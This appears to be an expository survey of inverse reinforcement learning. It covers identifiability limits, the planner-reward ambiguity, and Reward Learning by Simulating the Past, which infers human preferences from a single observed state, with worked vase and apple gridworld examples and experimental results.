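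Given the exact policy in a 5-by-5 grid world, the algorithm found all five changes in the reward over 50 time steps. From demonstrations, it needed 8 million trajectories to do as well, and with 200,000 it found only about one change on average. The other prior assumes that a few unknown features underlie the reward at every time step. Rewards learned this way from an exact policy predicted behaviour in grids with new walls or sticky squares almost as well as the true reward did. A prior like this selects one explanation without ruling out the others, so it will mislead the learner about somebody whose wishes constantly change.

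Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a weighted combination of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations therefore halve the error. With deterministic dynamics and an expert who fits the model, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They measure the error by its effect on behaviour and assume that every combination of weights has some effect.

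That assumption fails easily. If one feature is 1 when Alice is on a carpet and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when she isn't and 0 otherwise, the two always add up to 1. Raising both weights by the same amount then doesn't change what she does, so no amount of data will reveal it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend the identifiability results from finite tables to general state spaces, which include continuous positions and velocities.

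### What a person wants and how well they plan

So far the learner has known how Alice turns her wishes into actions, which is a substantial assumption even for her occasional use of the blue door. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, compares two accounts of such choices. Economists usually assume that the person had a reason at that moment that the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers often assume that the person values some randomness in their choices. Kang proves that, for a standard distribution of the hidden reasons, the two accounts predict exactly the same data. They still have different consequences for a robot. If Alice had a good reason to use the blue door, the robot would do her a disservice by steering her to the red one.

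Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and errors. Their argument starts from the fact that behaviour, however much the learner sees, reveals only the policy π = p(R).

For any reward whatsoever, some planner turns it into π. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observation therefore places no restriction on R unless the learner assumes something about p. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a reward is

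P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

summed over planners, and it has no value until the learner supplies P(p). Extra environments don't solve this as they solved the puzzle of the doors. An Alice who hates the study, but always plans for the opposite of what she wants, will also switch to the blue door after the swap.

Suppose the best policy beats the worst by M under some reward R, and no other reward gives a larger gap. If the robot's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it beats the worst by M − x. The worst policy under R is the best under the opposite reward, −R, so the robot's policy falls short by M − x under −R. Either x or M − x is at least M/2, so a robot that can't tell R from −R always risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

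The natural reply is that a perverse Alice is a far-fetched hypothesis, and that the learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour also generates her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are barely more complicated than the policy:

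- Alice wants nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- Alice gets a reward for each action that π prescribes, and her planner takes whatever pays most at once.
- Alice gets a penalty for each of those actions, and her planner takes whatever pays least.

A program for any of these needs the policy plus a few lines of code. For any sensible pair (p, R), reversing both the reward and the planner's use of it gives another pair that produces the same policy. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

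Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. A faithful account of human planning would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why this influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so any account involves many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the problem of the reversed twin doesn't depend on it. The whole argument does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

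### Assumptions about the planner

Most algorithms avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past does this by assuming, in its likelihood for the observed state, that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. This rules out a perverse Alice, so an intact vase counts as evidence that she cares about it. But the model allows only random mistakes. If somebody means to tidy up every evening and always puts it off, the learner will infer that they don't mind the mess.

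Researchers can add known biases to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer their strength together with the preferences. They can also try to learn the planner from data. Shah and others tried this in 2019, in work separate from that on single states. According to Skalse and Abate, they inferred the planner and the reward in two steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann see a promising first try in a version that starts from a nearly rational planner and adapts it to a biased person. That starting point is an assumption, and it excludes the reversed twin before learning begins.

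People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they specify what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, and they hope that a small set will let the learner infer the rest from data. This hope seems reasonable for the vase. Even the weak assumption that people don't systematically work against their own wishes rules out an Alice who longs for broken vases but carefully avoids every one, though not an Alice who walks around the vase from habit.

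### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error, but that a small mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward.

The two-room house shows how this can happen. Alice likes the study and has γ = 0.5, but the learner believes that γ = 0.49. If it considers only rewards for being in a room, it concludes that a step in the study is worth about 1.02 instead of 1, which is nearly right. If it allows any reward on states and actions, it can add Φ(s) − 0.49E[Φ(s′)] and fit her behaviour equally well. Let Φ be −1,000 for the study and 0 for the hall. Under the true discount factor, the added terms no longer cancel, and the difference of 0.01 multiplied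 by −1,000 leaves a penalty of 10 for every arrival in the study. An agent that follows this reward with γ = 0.5 will stay away from the room Alice likes. Limits on the size of rewards, or a prior against extreme ones, would prevent a distortion this large.

Experimental results are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Chan and others, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. They also cite a 2020 study by Freedman and others on learners that are mistaken about which options a person had, which was catastrophic in some cases. A learner that sees only one state can easily make this mistake. If a rope kept Alice away from the vase all day and somebody took it down before the robot arrived, the robot can't tell from the intact vase whether she cares about it.

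## How past actions are inferred from a final state

Once the learner has assumed how Alice turns her wishes into actions, it can predict what kind of room she would probably leave behind for any guess about those wishes. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a brute-force method based on this. The learner simulates what Alice would do under every possible reward function and keeps the functions that lead to a room like the one it found. An intact vase rules out most reward functions, but dust on the vase rules out almost none, because dust settles whatever Alice wants.

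Since no computer could try every possible reward, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) calculates the exact probability of the observed state under one set of reward weights, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

### From a reward to the probability of a state

RLSP first works out how Alice would act if her weights were θ. Time runs from −T, when she set out, to 0, when the robot arrives, and the calculation goes backwards from the end:

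Q_t(s, a) = θᵀf(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp Q_t(s, a)

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

The first sum is over next states and the second over actions. V_1 is zero in every state, because rewards after the robot's arrival don't count. The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equations*. In ordinary planning, the value V of a state is the Q of its best action. Here V is somewhat larger when several actions are good. For example, if two actions each have a Q of 0, V is ln 2, or about 0.69. The third line is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1.

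These equations come from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). Many policies can reproduce the average features of a person's behaviour, and Ziebart and his colleagues choose the most random one. They prove that this choice gives the best guarantee against bad predictions of the person's actions.

The probability of one complete past τ is a product over the steps from −T to −1:

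p(τ | θ) = p(s_-T) × Π π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

RLSP maximises the likelihood of s_0, which, as before, is the sum over all the pasts that end there:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum is easier to picture when the dynamics are deterministic and the robot knows the start state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that in this case the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. So p(s_0 | θ) is the sum of exp(total reward) over the paths that end in s_0, divided by the same sum over all paths.

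Gleave and Toyer warn against multiplying the exponential of each path's total reward by its transition probabilities when chance affects the outcome. A learner that uses this shortcut models Alice as taking wild risks whenever the possible reward is large enough, as though she could control the random outcomes.

### Ten passes by a vase

Suppose Alice crosses the room n times. Each time, she takes one of two equally long routes, and one of them goes through the vase. If she is indifferent, she picks each route half the time, and the vase survives with probability 0.5^n. If taking the vase's route costs her 3, she takes the safe one with probability

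1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.953

and the vase survives with probability 0.953^n. An intact vase is therefore 0.953/0.5, or about 1.9, times as likely after one pass if she cares. After ten passes it is about 630 times as likely. A robot that began with a 1% probability that Alice cares should raise it to about 2% after one pass and 86% after ten.

This calculation treats each pass as a separate decision. Alice receives a penalty of 3 every time she takes the route with the vase, even if the vase is already broken. The soft Bellman equations can also model an Alice who looks ahead, but the answer then depends on how the reward function penalizes the damage.

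| When Alice pays the cost of 3 | Chance that the vase survives ten passes | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every pass along the vase's route | 0.62 | 630 | 86% |
| At every step while the vase is broken | 0.95 | 970 | 91% |
| Once, when the vase breaks | 0.02 | 20 | 17% |

The second row is closest to RLSP, whose reward depends on the state and so penalizes a broken vase at every step. Breaking the vase early therefore leads to a large total penalty, so Alice is especially careful at the beginning.

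In the third row, Alice is penalized only once for breaking the vase. After that she has two routes without further penalty, and the softened values add 0.69 per pass for having both. With nine passes left, this comes to about 6.2, which is more than the penalty for breaking the vase. She therefore breaks it on the first pass 49% of the time, even though she is supposed to care about it. The likelihood ratio never exceeds e³, or about 20, however many passes she makes. A real person wouldn't smash a vase to have more ways of crossing a room, so this result comes from the model of choice.

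If the vase were replaced with a carpet that shows no footprints, the room would look the same whichever route Alice took. The likelihood ratio would be 1 after any number of passes, so the prior would stay at 1%. If the carpet did show footprints, finding it clean would be as informative as finding the vase intact. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that finds an untrodden carpet and infers that people have been avoiding it.

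### Finding better weights

With two hypotheses, the robot can simply compare likelihoods. With many features, it needs to know which way to change each weight, and the gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) provides this. For any positive function p, ∇p = p∇ln p. Applying this to the sum over pasts gives

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ ∇p(τ | θ) / p(s_0 | θ)

= Σ [p(τ | θ) / p(s_0 | θ)] ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

= Σ p(τ | s_0, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

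The robot can therefore treat each possible past as a recorded demonstration, calculate how it would change the weights, and average the results. Each past counts in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights. Statisticians call this Fisher's identity. *Forward Smoothing using Sequential Monte Carlo* (Del Moral, Doucet and Singh, 2010) uses it to fit models of processes that can be observed only indirectly.

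The gradient for a single past comes from Alice's choices, because neither the dynamics nor the start state depends on θ. Let F_t(s) be the total features she can expect from time t to time 0 if she is in s and follows her policy. F_t(s) is also the gradient of V_t(s), since raising a weight slightly raises the value of a state in proportion to how much of that feature lies ahead. Each choice then contributes

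g_t(s, a) = f(s) + E[F_{t+1}(s′)] − F_t(s)

The first two terms are the features Alice can expect once she has chosen a, and the last term is what she could expect before choosing. If the current weights make her indifferent, she can expect 0.5 collisions with the vase on the next pass before she chooses, and none after she chooses the safe route. The difference is −0.5, so each safe pass pushes the weight on collisions down.

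Chance events don't contribute to g, because it averages over the possible next states. For example, if a vase happens not to fall from an unstable shelf, its survival adds nothing to g, because Alice did nothing to keep it intact. Ziebart and colleagues' usual calculation subtracts the features expected under their model from the features in the demonstrations, and relies on good and bad luck cancelling out over many demonstrations. Shah and colleagues couldn't rely on that with a single state, so they derived the exact gradient.

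The remaining difficulty is the number of pasts. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4^20 sequences of actions, or about a trillion. RLSP avoids listing them by grouping together all the pasts that have reached the same state at the same time. For each group it stores two quantities: the total probability p_t(s), and G_t(s), which adds up each past's probability multiplied by its contributions g so far. It updates both by moving forwards through time:

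p_{t+1}(s′) = Σ p_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [G_t(s) + p_t(s) g_t(s, a)]

Both sums are over s and a. The calculation starts with the given start-state probabilities and G_-T = 0, and ends with the gradient, G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0). The grouping is exact because what Alice does next depends on her current state and the time, not on how she got there. Del Moral and colleagues derive a recursion with the same structure and remark that researchers have independently rediscovered it several times.

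Each round of RLSP therefore computes Q, V, the policy and F in a backward pass, computes p and G in a forward pass, and then slightly adjusts the weights. On a 10-by-10 floor with deterministic moves, each forward pass takes about 8,000 updates instead of summing over a trillion paths. But the method has to visit every state, so adding ten vases that can each be whole or broken multiplies the work by 1,024. Larger environments need an approximation, such as a learned model that runs backwards from s_0.

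Another option is to simulate Alice forwards many times and count how often she produces the observed evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) applies this method to any summary of a path, such as how long a commute took. A final state is one such summary. On small grids, the simulations recovered the reward about as accurately as an exact sum over paths. The comparison was limited to paths of at most 12 steps because the exact sum was so slow. Simulation works badly when the evidence is improbable. An indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact after ten passes in only one of every 1,024 simulations on average, so a batch of 1,000 has a 38% chance of containing no such case. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore also try accepting simulations close enough to the evidence.

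Gradient ascent can also get stuck at a local optimum. With complete demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues' problem is convex, so gradient ascent always leads to the best weights. Hiding part of the record removes that guarantee, because two different pasts may each explain the evidence well, with worse explanations in between. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes a method for robots that see only part of an expert's path. The method repeats the search from random weights because any one search may get stuck. A learner with one state sees even less of the path.

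### What the robot has to know already

A robot that didn't know the dynamics wouldn't know that dust settles by itself. It would have to conclude that Alice put the dust on the vase, and would infer that she likes dusty vases.

The robot also needs the features. If its list doesn't include broken vases, no weight can express that Alice cares about them.

A wrong horizon T can make the robot badly overconfident. If it assumes ten passes when Alice made only one, it will be 86% sure that she cares, when it should be 2% sure. RLSP also assumes that Alice planned for exactly T steps and that her plans ended when the robot arrived, so if the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes having boxes in the living room.

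The prior over start states determines which changes Alice could have made. Two apples in a basket are evidence that she picked them if the basket began empty, but not if they were there all along. The start state also determines which objects were in her way. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, RLSP learned almost nothing about a vase that was far from her route.

Finally, the robot needs a prior over the weights. In the version of the vase example with separate decisions, the gradient after n safe passes is

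−n / (1 + e^−θ)

where θ is the weight on taking the vase's route. This is negative for every θ, so the likelihood alone would push the weight down forever. An Alice who hates breaking vases infinitely explains the intact vase best of all. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which adds a pull back towards zero that grows with the size of the weight. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the search stops at about −0.40 after one pass and −1.63 after ten. The size of the inferred weight therefore depends partly on how wide a prior the designer chose.

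### An Alice who wanted exactly this

An even worse reward also has a high likelihood. This is the useless one mentioned earlier, which rewards Alice only for being in exactly s_0. If this reward is large and she can reach s_0, she will almost certainly end up there, so the observed state has a probability close to 1. A reward for keeping vases intact gives s_0 a lower probability because it doesn't determine which square she will be standing on. But the reward for being in s_0 doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a chair moved by an inch.

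Lindner and colleagues therefore don't use the gradient to learn the features, since one state contains too little information to show which features matter. Fixing the features limits how narrowly the reward can favour s_0. For example, if the reward depends only on the number of broken vases, it gives s_0 the same value as every other state with that number of broken vases, including states in which the robot has reached the purple door.

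A longer list of features can reintroduce the problem. Shah and colleagues' apple-picking gridworld has a feature for every square the agent could stand on, so the learner could explain Alice's final position by giving that square's feature a huge weight. The Gaussian prior discourages this by making large weights improbable.

A prior can also exclude the degenerate answer, that Alice wanted exactly s_0, by giving equal weight to her wanting exactly any other state. A room with 100 squares and ten vases has 102,400 possible states. If Alice is equally likely to want each one and always gets what she wants, the probability of s_0 is 1/102,400. If she instead leaves all ten vases intact with probability 0.6 and is equally likely to finish on any square, the probability of s_0 is 0.006, about 600 times higher. Maximum likelihood gets this comparison wrong because it uses the observed state to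 pick the one wish that matches it.

Lindner and colleagues describe another degenerate explanation, in which Alice started in s_0 and did nothing. They didn't encounter it in their experiments, but they note that the learner may need information about the start state to rule it out.

Even with sensible features and priors, RLSP tends to favour leaving the environment as it is. Shah and colleagues expect the inferred reward to give s_0 the highest value of any state, because the method assumes that Alice was optimising when she arrived there. A robot that follows only this reward will probably stand still if it can. They therefore add the inferred reward to the reward for the robot's task, and have to choose how to weight the two.

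### One best guess or a range of possibilities

RLSP returns a single set of weights, the most probable one given the state and the prior. This can hide how little the robot has learned. In the vase example, the most probable weight after one pass is −0.40, which suggests a mild preference for keeping the vase, but the full posterior has a standard deviation of 0.91 and gives a 33% probability that Alice would rather break it. After ten passes, the standard deviation is 0.66 and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

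The robot learns even less about the carpet. With the same prior, its best guess for the carpet's weight is 0, which it would also report if it had watched Alice for years and found that she didn't care about the carpet. The two cases differ in the posterior, which would be narrow after years of observation but here is as wide as the prior.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the idea of computing a probability distribution over rewards. Shah and colleagues adapted this approach to a single state using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which samples from a distribution too complicated to write down. The algorithm starts with random weights and proposes a small random change. It then solves the soft Bellman equations again and compares the new p(s_0 | θ)p(θ) with the old one. If the new value is higher, it accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts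 the change with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. In the long run, it visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

In early tests, this sampling method was slower and noisier than RLSP, and Shah and colleagues did not pursue it. They had also averaged the samples into a single set of weights, which discards the information about uncertainty.

Averaging is reasonable if the robot has to act at once and only the expected result matters. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), Ramachandran and Amir showed that planning with the posterior mean minimises the expected loss. A plan's total reward is a weighted sum of its features, so averaging the total over the posterior gives the same result as calculating it with the average weights. But a robot that can ask questions, or that must avoid even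 a small chance of disaster, needs the rest of the distribution. For example, it could walk round the carpet until it has asked Alice about it, but the best guess of 0 gives it no reason to do so.

The posterior also shows how the weights depend on each other. In one of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's grids, path lengths gave a good estimate of the ratio between two rewards but left their overall scale uncertain. They also fitted a model of how people search a computer menu, using little more than how long each search took. They estimated that an eye fixation lasted around 260 milliseconds, but were less certain how often people remembered the menu's layout. Longer fixations and worse memory both slow a search down, so worse memory could partly offset the effect of shorter fixations on search time.

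The main argument for a point estimate is that it takes less computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in fairly simple environments, while point estimates had scaled to simulated robots. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended sampling to continuous environments and found that staying close to the true posterior improved imitation but required much more computation. Faster approximations can misjudge the uncertainty that the posterior is meant to capture. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returned to sampling after finding one such approximation unreliable for deciding what to ask the expert. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an earlier method's single estimate of Q makes the posterior much too narrow,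 and models the uncertainty in Q directly. These three methods learn from demonstrations that include actions. With a single state, the learner also has to sum over possible pasts every time it evaluates a new set of weights.

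## Which preferences leave a mark on the environment

A preference shows in the observed state only if it makes that state more probable than rival preferences do. For two sets of reward weights, θ and θ′, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

p(s_0 | θ) / p(s_0 | θ′)

The ratio can move far from 1 only if Alice was able to affect the feature and her ordinary activity was likely to change it if she had no preference about it. She must also have been around long enough for this to happen, and the change must have lasted until the robot arrived.

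An intact vase shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an indifferent Alice has a chance b of breaking the vase on each of n crossings, while an Alice who cares never breaks it. Suppose also that somebody replaces a broken vase before the robot arrives with probability m. Then

p(intact | indifferent) = (1 − b)^n + m[1 − (1 − b)^n]

and the ratio is 1 divided by this number. With the earlier values of b = 0.2 and n = 20, and no replacement, it is about 87. It falls to 1.2 if Alice rarely comes near the vase, so that b = 0.01, and to 1.25 if she crosses the room only once. If m = 0.5, the ratio stays below 2 however long she lives there.

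A vase that Alice can't reach and a vase that she has no reason to go near both give b = 0. But if she had wanted the second vase broken and had time, she could have gone out of her way to break it. Finding it intact is therefore evidence that she had no wish to see it broken, but it doesn't show that she would mind if it broke.

The same conditions apply to tasks, except that her ordinary activity must have been unlikely to produce the result. Apples don't get into a basket by themselves, so a basket of apples is evidence that somebody wanted them there.

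The first condition requires the robot to know what Alice could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* makes this explicit by treating s_0 as her choice from a set of states that she could have left behind:

P(s_0 | r) ∝ exp(β × average total reward of the pasts that end in s_0)

The robot has to guess this set, and it will guess wrongly if, for example, it doesn't know about a rope that kept Alice away from the vase.

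### The gridworlds of 2019

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in 2019 on five small gridworlds with known dynamics and hand-coded features. In all but one easy variant, the robot's stated reward, θ_spec, omits something that matters in the true reward. The robot infers Alice's weights from s_0 and then plans with the sum

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

where λ sets how much the stated reward counts. Suppose that walking round a vase costs the robot two time steps at the purple door, each worth λ. Suppose also that the inferred weight on broken vases is −0.5 per step and that ten steps remain. The detour costs 2λ and saves 5, so the robot spares the vase only if λ is below 2.5.

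Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others. One simply follows the stated reward. Another also pays a penalty for any deviation from the features of s_0:

R(s) = θ_specᵀf(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

The third uses *relative reachability*, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2018. It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

Penalties for changing the environment are appealing because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes are for the worse. But these penalties also discourage changes that people want. In an example from Shah and Krasheninnikov, a robot asked to get coffee might buy it rather than make it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine.

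The table gives the results when RLSP knows where Alice started.

| Gridworld | Stated reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
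| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with a vase, the stated reward has a weight of 1 on being at the purple door, and the true reward also has a weight of −1 on broken vases. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. RLSP also mistakenly inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because the paths to Alice's own door usually cross them.

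The toy train tests whether a method can distinguish what Alice did from what happens anyway. The train moves along a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. RLSP inferred negative weights on broken trains and broken vases. It put no weight on the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants. The robot that penalised every deviation broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place.

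In the apple gridworld, the stated reward is zero, so the robot has to infer the task. There are three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative one on apples still on the trees, and a small positive one on carrying an apple. The last two weights are spurious, but the robot still harvested apples, which neither of the side-effect penalties used for comparison gave it any reason to do.

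In the battery gridworld, Alice wants a side effect, which is that batteries get used up to keep a train running. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, and one is left while the train is still running. The stated reward includes both the train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot fetched the last battery, waited at the door, and left only to deliver the battery to the train.

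RLSP also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries. An Alice who wanted to get rid of batteries would have put one in the train too, so the two explanations make s_0 nearly equally probable. The mistake was harmless because the robot would use the battery under either explanation. If the gridworld had contained a bin, the robot might have thrown the battery away.

RLSP failed only with the distant vase. Alice starts in the bottom left corner, and her shortest path to her goal doesn't pass near the vase, which is on the robot's path. RLSP therefore inferred a weight close to zero, so the robot broke the vase. Both penalties kept the robot from breaking it because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

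### What the robot gains from simulating the past

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues repeated these tests with Deep RLSP, their version of the algorithm for larger environments, and the robot behaved as it had with RLSP. They also tried a simpler method that weights each feature in proportion to its value in s_0, without simulating any past. Because one battery remained in s_0, this method rewarded the robot for keeping it. In the apple gridworld, the method rewarded the robot for staying near its original position, so the robot avoided the farthest tree.

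The simpler method also learned nothing about the vase in the first room, because the feature counts broken vases and the count in s_0 was zero. Lindner and colleagues expect the method would have worked if the feature had counted intact vases instead. The battery example is therefore better evidence than the vase that simulating the past helps, since the robot has to recognise that Alice used up a battery on purpose.

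All these successes depend partly on the choice of λ, which Shah and colleagues tuned for every method. Lindner and colleagues attached λ to the inferred reward instead, and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the stated reward led to bad behaviour. If an instruction were already complete, the same procedure would keep raising λ until the robot stopped following the instruction properly.

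Shah and colleagues also tried combining the rewards by using a Gaussian prior centred on θ_spec. This seems more principled than adding the rewards, but it assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles her instruction. She usually gives an instruction because she wants the robot to change something, so we should expect the two to differ. In the experiments, both methods performed about equally well, though adding did slightly better. Adding also works when the rewards use different features.

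Later work treats the sum as a baseline. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that the sum produces a single reward even when the two sources conflict. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, produces a distribution over rewards. It simulates agents that follow one reward or the other in varying proportions, then finds a reward that explains each mixture of behaviour.

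Inferred weights can be small. In one test, RLSP observed a kitchen containing one finished cake and inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost zero on the other features. If the inferred reward is added to a hand-written one with λ = 1, a hand-written weight of 1 on toast easily outweighs the 0.1 on cakes.

### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

A robot will rarely know the start state. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with a uniform prior over all possible start states. Most of the results hardly changed, but the robot no longer broke the distant vase.

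An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it because some of the possible pasts begin at the purple door, and the shortest path from there to her goal goes through the vase. Suppose a tenth of the possible start states have a shortest path through the vase, and an indifferent Alice breaks it half the time in those cases. The vase then survives with probability 0.95 if she is indifferent and 1 if she always avoids it, so the likelihood ratio in favour of caring is only about 1.05. But even a small negative weight on breaking the vase can change the robot's path if the detour is short.

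Shah and colleagues think uncertainty helps here because the robot no longer overfits to the few pasts that are consistent with a known start. Lindner and colleagues say an algorithm should learn nothing significant from this gridworld. Their reading seems more accurate if Alice did start in the corner, since the robot then protects the vase on the basis of journeys she never made. It would have protected an empty cardboard box in the same place for the same reason.

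Uncertainty weakened some of the other inferences. The penalty on broken vases in the first room shrank, because in many possible pasts Alice had no chance to break one. The mistaken liking for carpets disappeared. The weight on apples in the basket also fell, since one or two might have been there from the start, but the robot still harvested apples. The penalty on breaking the train grew slightly, perhaps because Alice has more opportunities to step on the track when she starts closer to it.

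### Too short or too long a horizon

The robot also has to assume a horizon T, the number of steps the person acted before the robot observed the state. If it assumes too few steps, it learns little about either prohibitions or tasks, because one or two actions could serve many different goals. Even if the robot knew exactly which actions the person took, it would remain uncertain about what the person wanted.

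If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been acting, it becomes too confident about prohibitions, as it did when it assumed she had passed the vase ten times instead of once. The same error makes it less confident that she cares about a task, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she wasn't very interested in apples.

Suppose Alice puts an apple in the basket at 20% of time steps if she is keen and at 2% if she hardly cares. After 10 steps, a basket with exactly two apples is about 20 times as likely if she is keen. If the robot assumes she had 100 steps, the same basket is about 4 million times as likely if she hardly cares.

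In the experiments, RLSP with too long a horizon still inferred what the robot should not do, but it did worse in the apple gridworld. It also had trouble with the batteries because, given the train's remaining charge, an Alice who had acted for 100 steps must have waited until the 98th to insert the battery, and no reward function explains that delay well.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong horizon does no harm in these gridworlds, because at worst the robot does about as well as it would with the stated reward alone. They warn that this may not hold in real environments, where people make long plans and the robot may see only part of a plan.

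In every gridworld with a breakable vase, the true reward penalises breaking it, so extra confidence in that prohibition could only help the robot. The experiments don't test what happens when a robot overestimates T and becomes confident in a prohibition that Alice doesn't care about.

### Air, mess and shared rooms

People want breathable air, but a robot using RLSP would not infer this from the atmosphere. The air would contain oxygen whether or not people wanted it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Shah and colleagues use this example to show the limits of their assumption that people's actions have optimised the environment for them. People have also added a lot of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and a robot that didn't recognise this as a by-product of other activities might wrongly conclude that they wanted more of it.

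Shah and colleagues reply that this hardly matters for a household robot, though it may become important for more capable systems. A penalty for any deviation would protect the air, as it did the distant vase, because it doesn't depend on who produced the current state. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that penalties comparing the robot's effects with doing nothing are a poor guide when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, as it does for a train with a dying battery.

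Bob's messy room violates a different assumption, that RLSP's model includes everything that competed for Bob's time. Bob could have tidied the room, but he was too busy, and if the model leaves out his job, the mess looks like something he doesn't mind. Suppose a Bob who doesn't care leaves a mess with probability 0.9, while a Bob who likes a tidy room leaves one with probability 0.05 if he has time and 0.9 if he doesn't. A robot that assumes he had time will calculate that the mess is 18 times as likely if he doesn't care as if he likes a tidy room. The ratio falls to 1.9 if the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to his having been busy.

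A better model of Bob's life would therefore make the robot less confident, but it wouldn't show how tidy he wants the room to be. Lindner and colleagues conclude that information from the state can't fully replace other ways of learning what people want. If Bob asks the robot to clean, the stated reward can supply the preference, provided λ is large enough for it to outweigh an inferred reward that favours leaving the room alone.

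RLSP assumes that a single agent shaped the environment, which isn't true of a room that several people have shaped. If one housemate wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and the other wants it at 22, they may settle on 20. RLSP would then infer that one person prefers 20 degrees, although neither housemate does. Lindner and colleagues think such settings will probably need new algorithms, because each person acts under constraints that the others impose.

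Shah and colleagues suggest separating what people share from what they are each trying to do. Almost everyone in a house prefers the vases intact, while their errands differ. A model could give all of them the same weights θ_frame for what should stay as it is, and give each person separate weights for their own tasks. The robot would then use

θ_frame + λθ_spec

This would also keep it from taking on Alice's errands as well as its own. One person whose tasks change over time could provide the same kind of evidence. But the proposal assumes that people agree about what should stay the same, so it doesn't resolve the argument over the thermostat.

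### Shelves and office software

Robotics researchers have since studied a narrower version of the problem, in which a robot has to put things away where their owner would. *ConSOR* (2023) infers a person's organising scheme from the objects already in place, without being told the goal. A half-filled pantry may fit several schemes, so, as in the broader problem, the robot may be unable to tell which one the owner uses.

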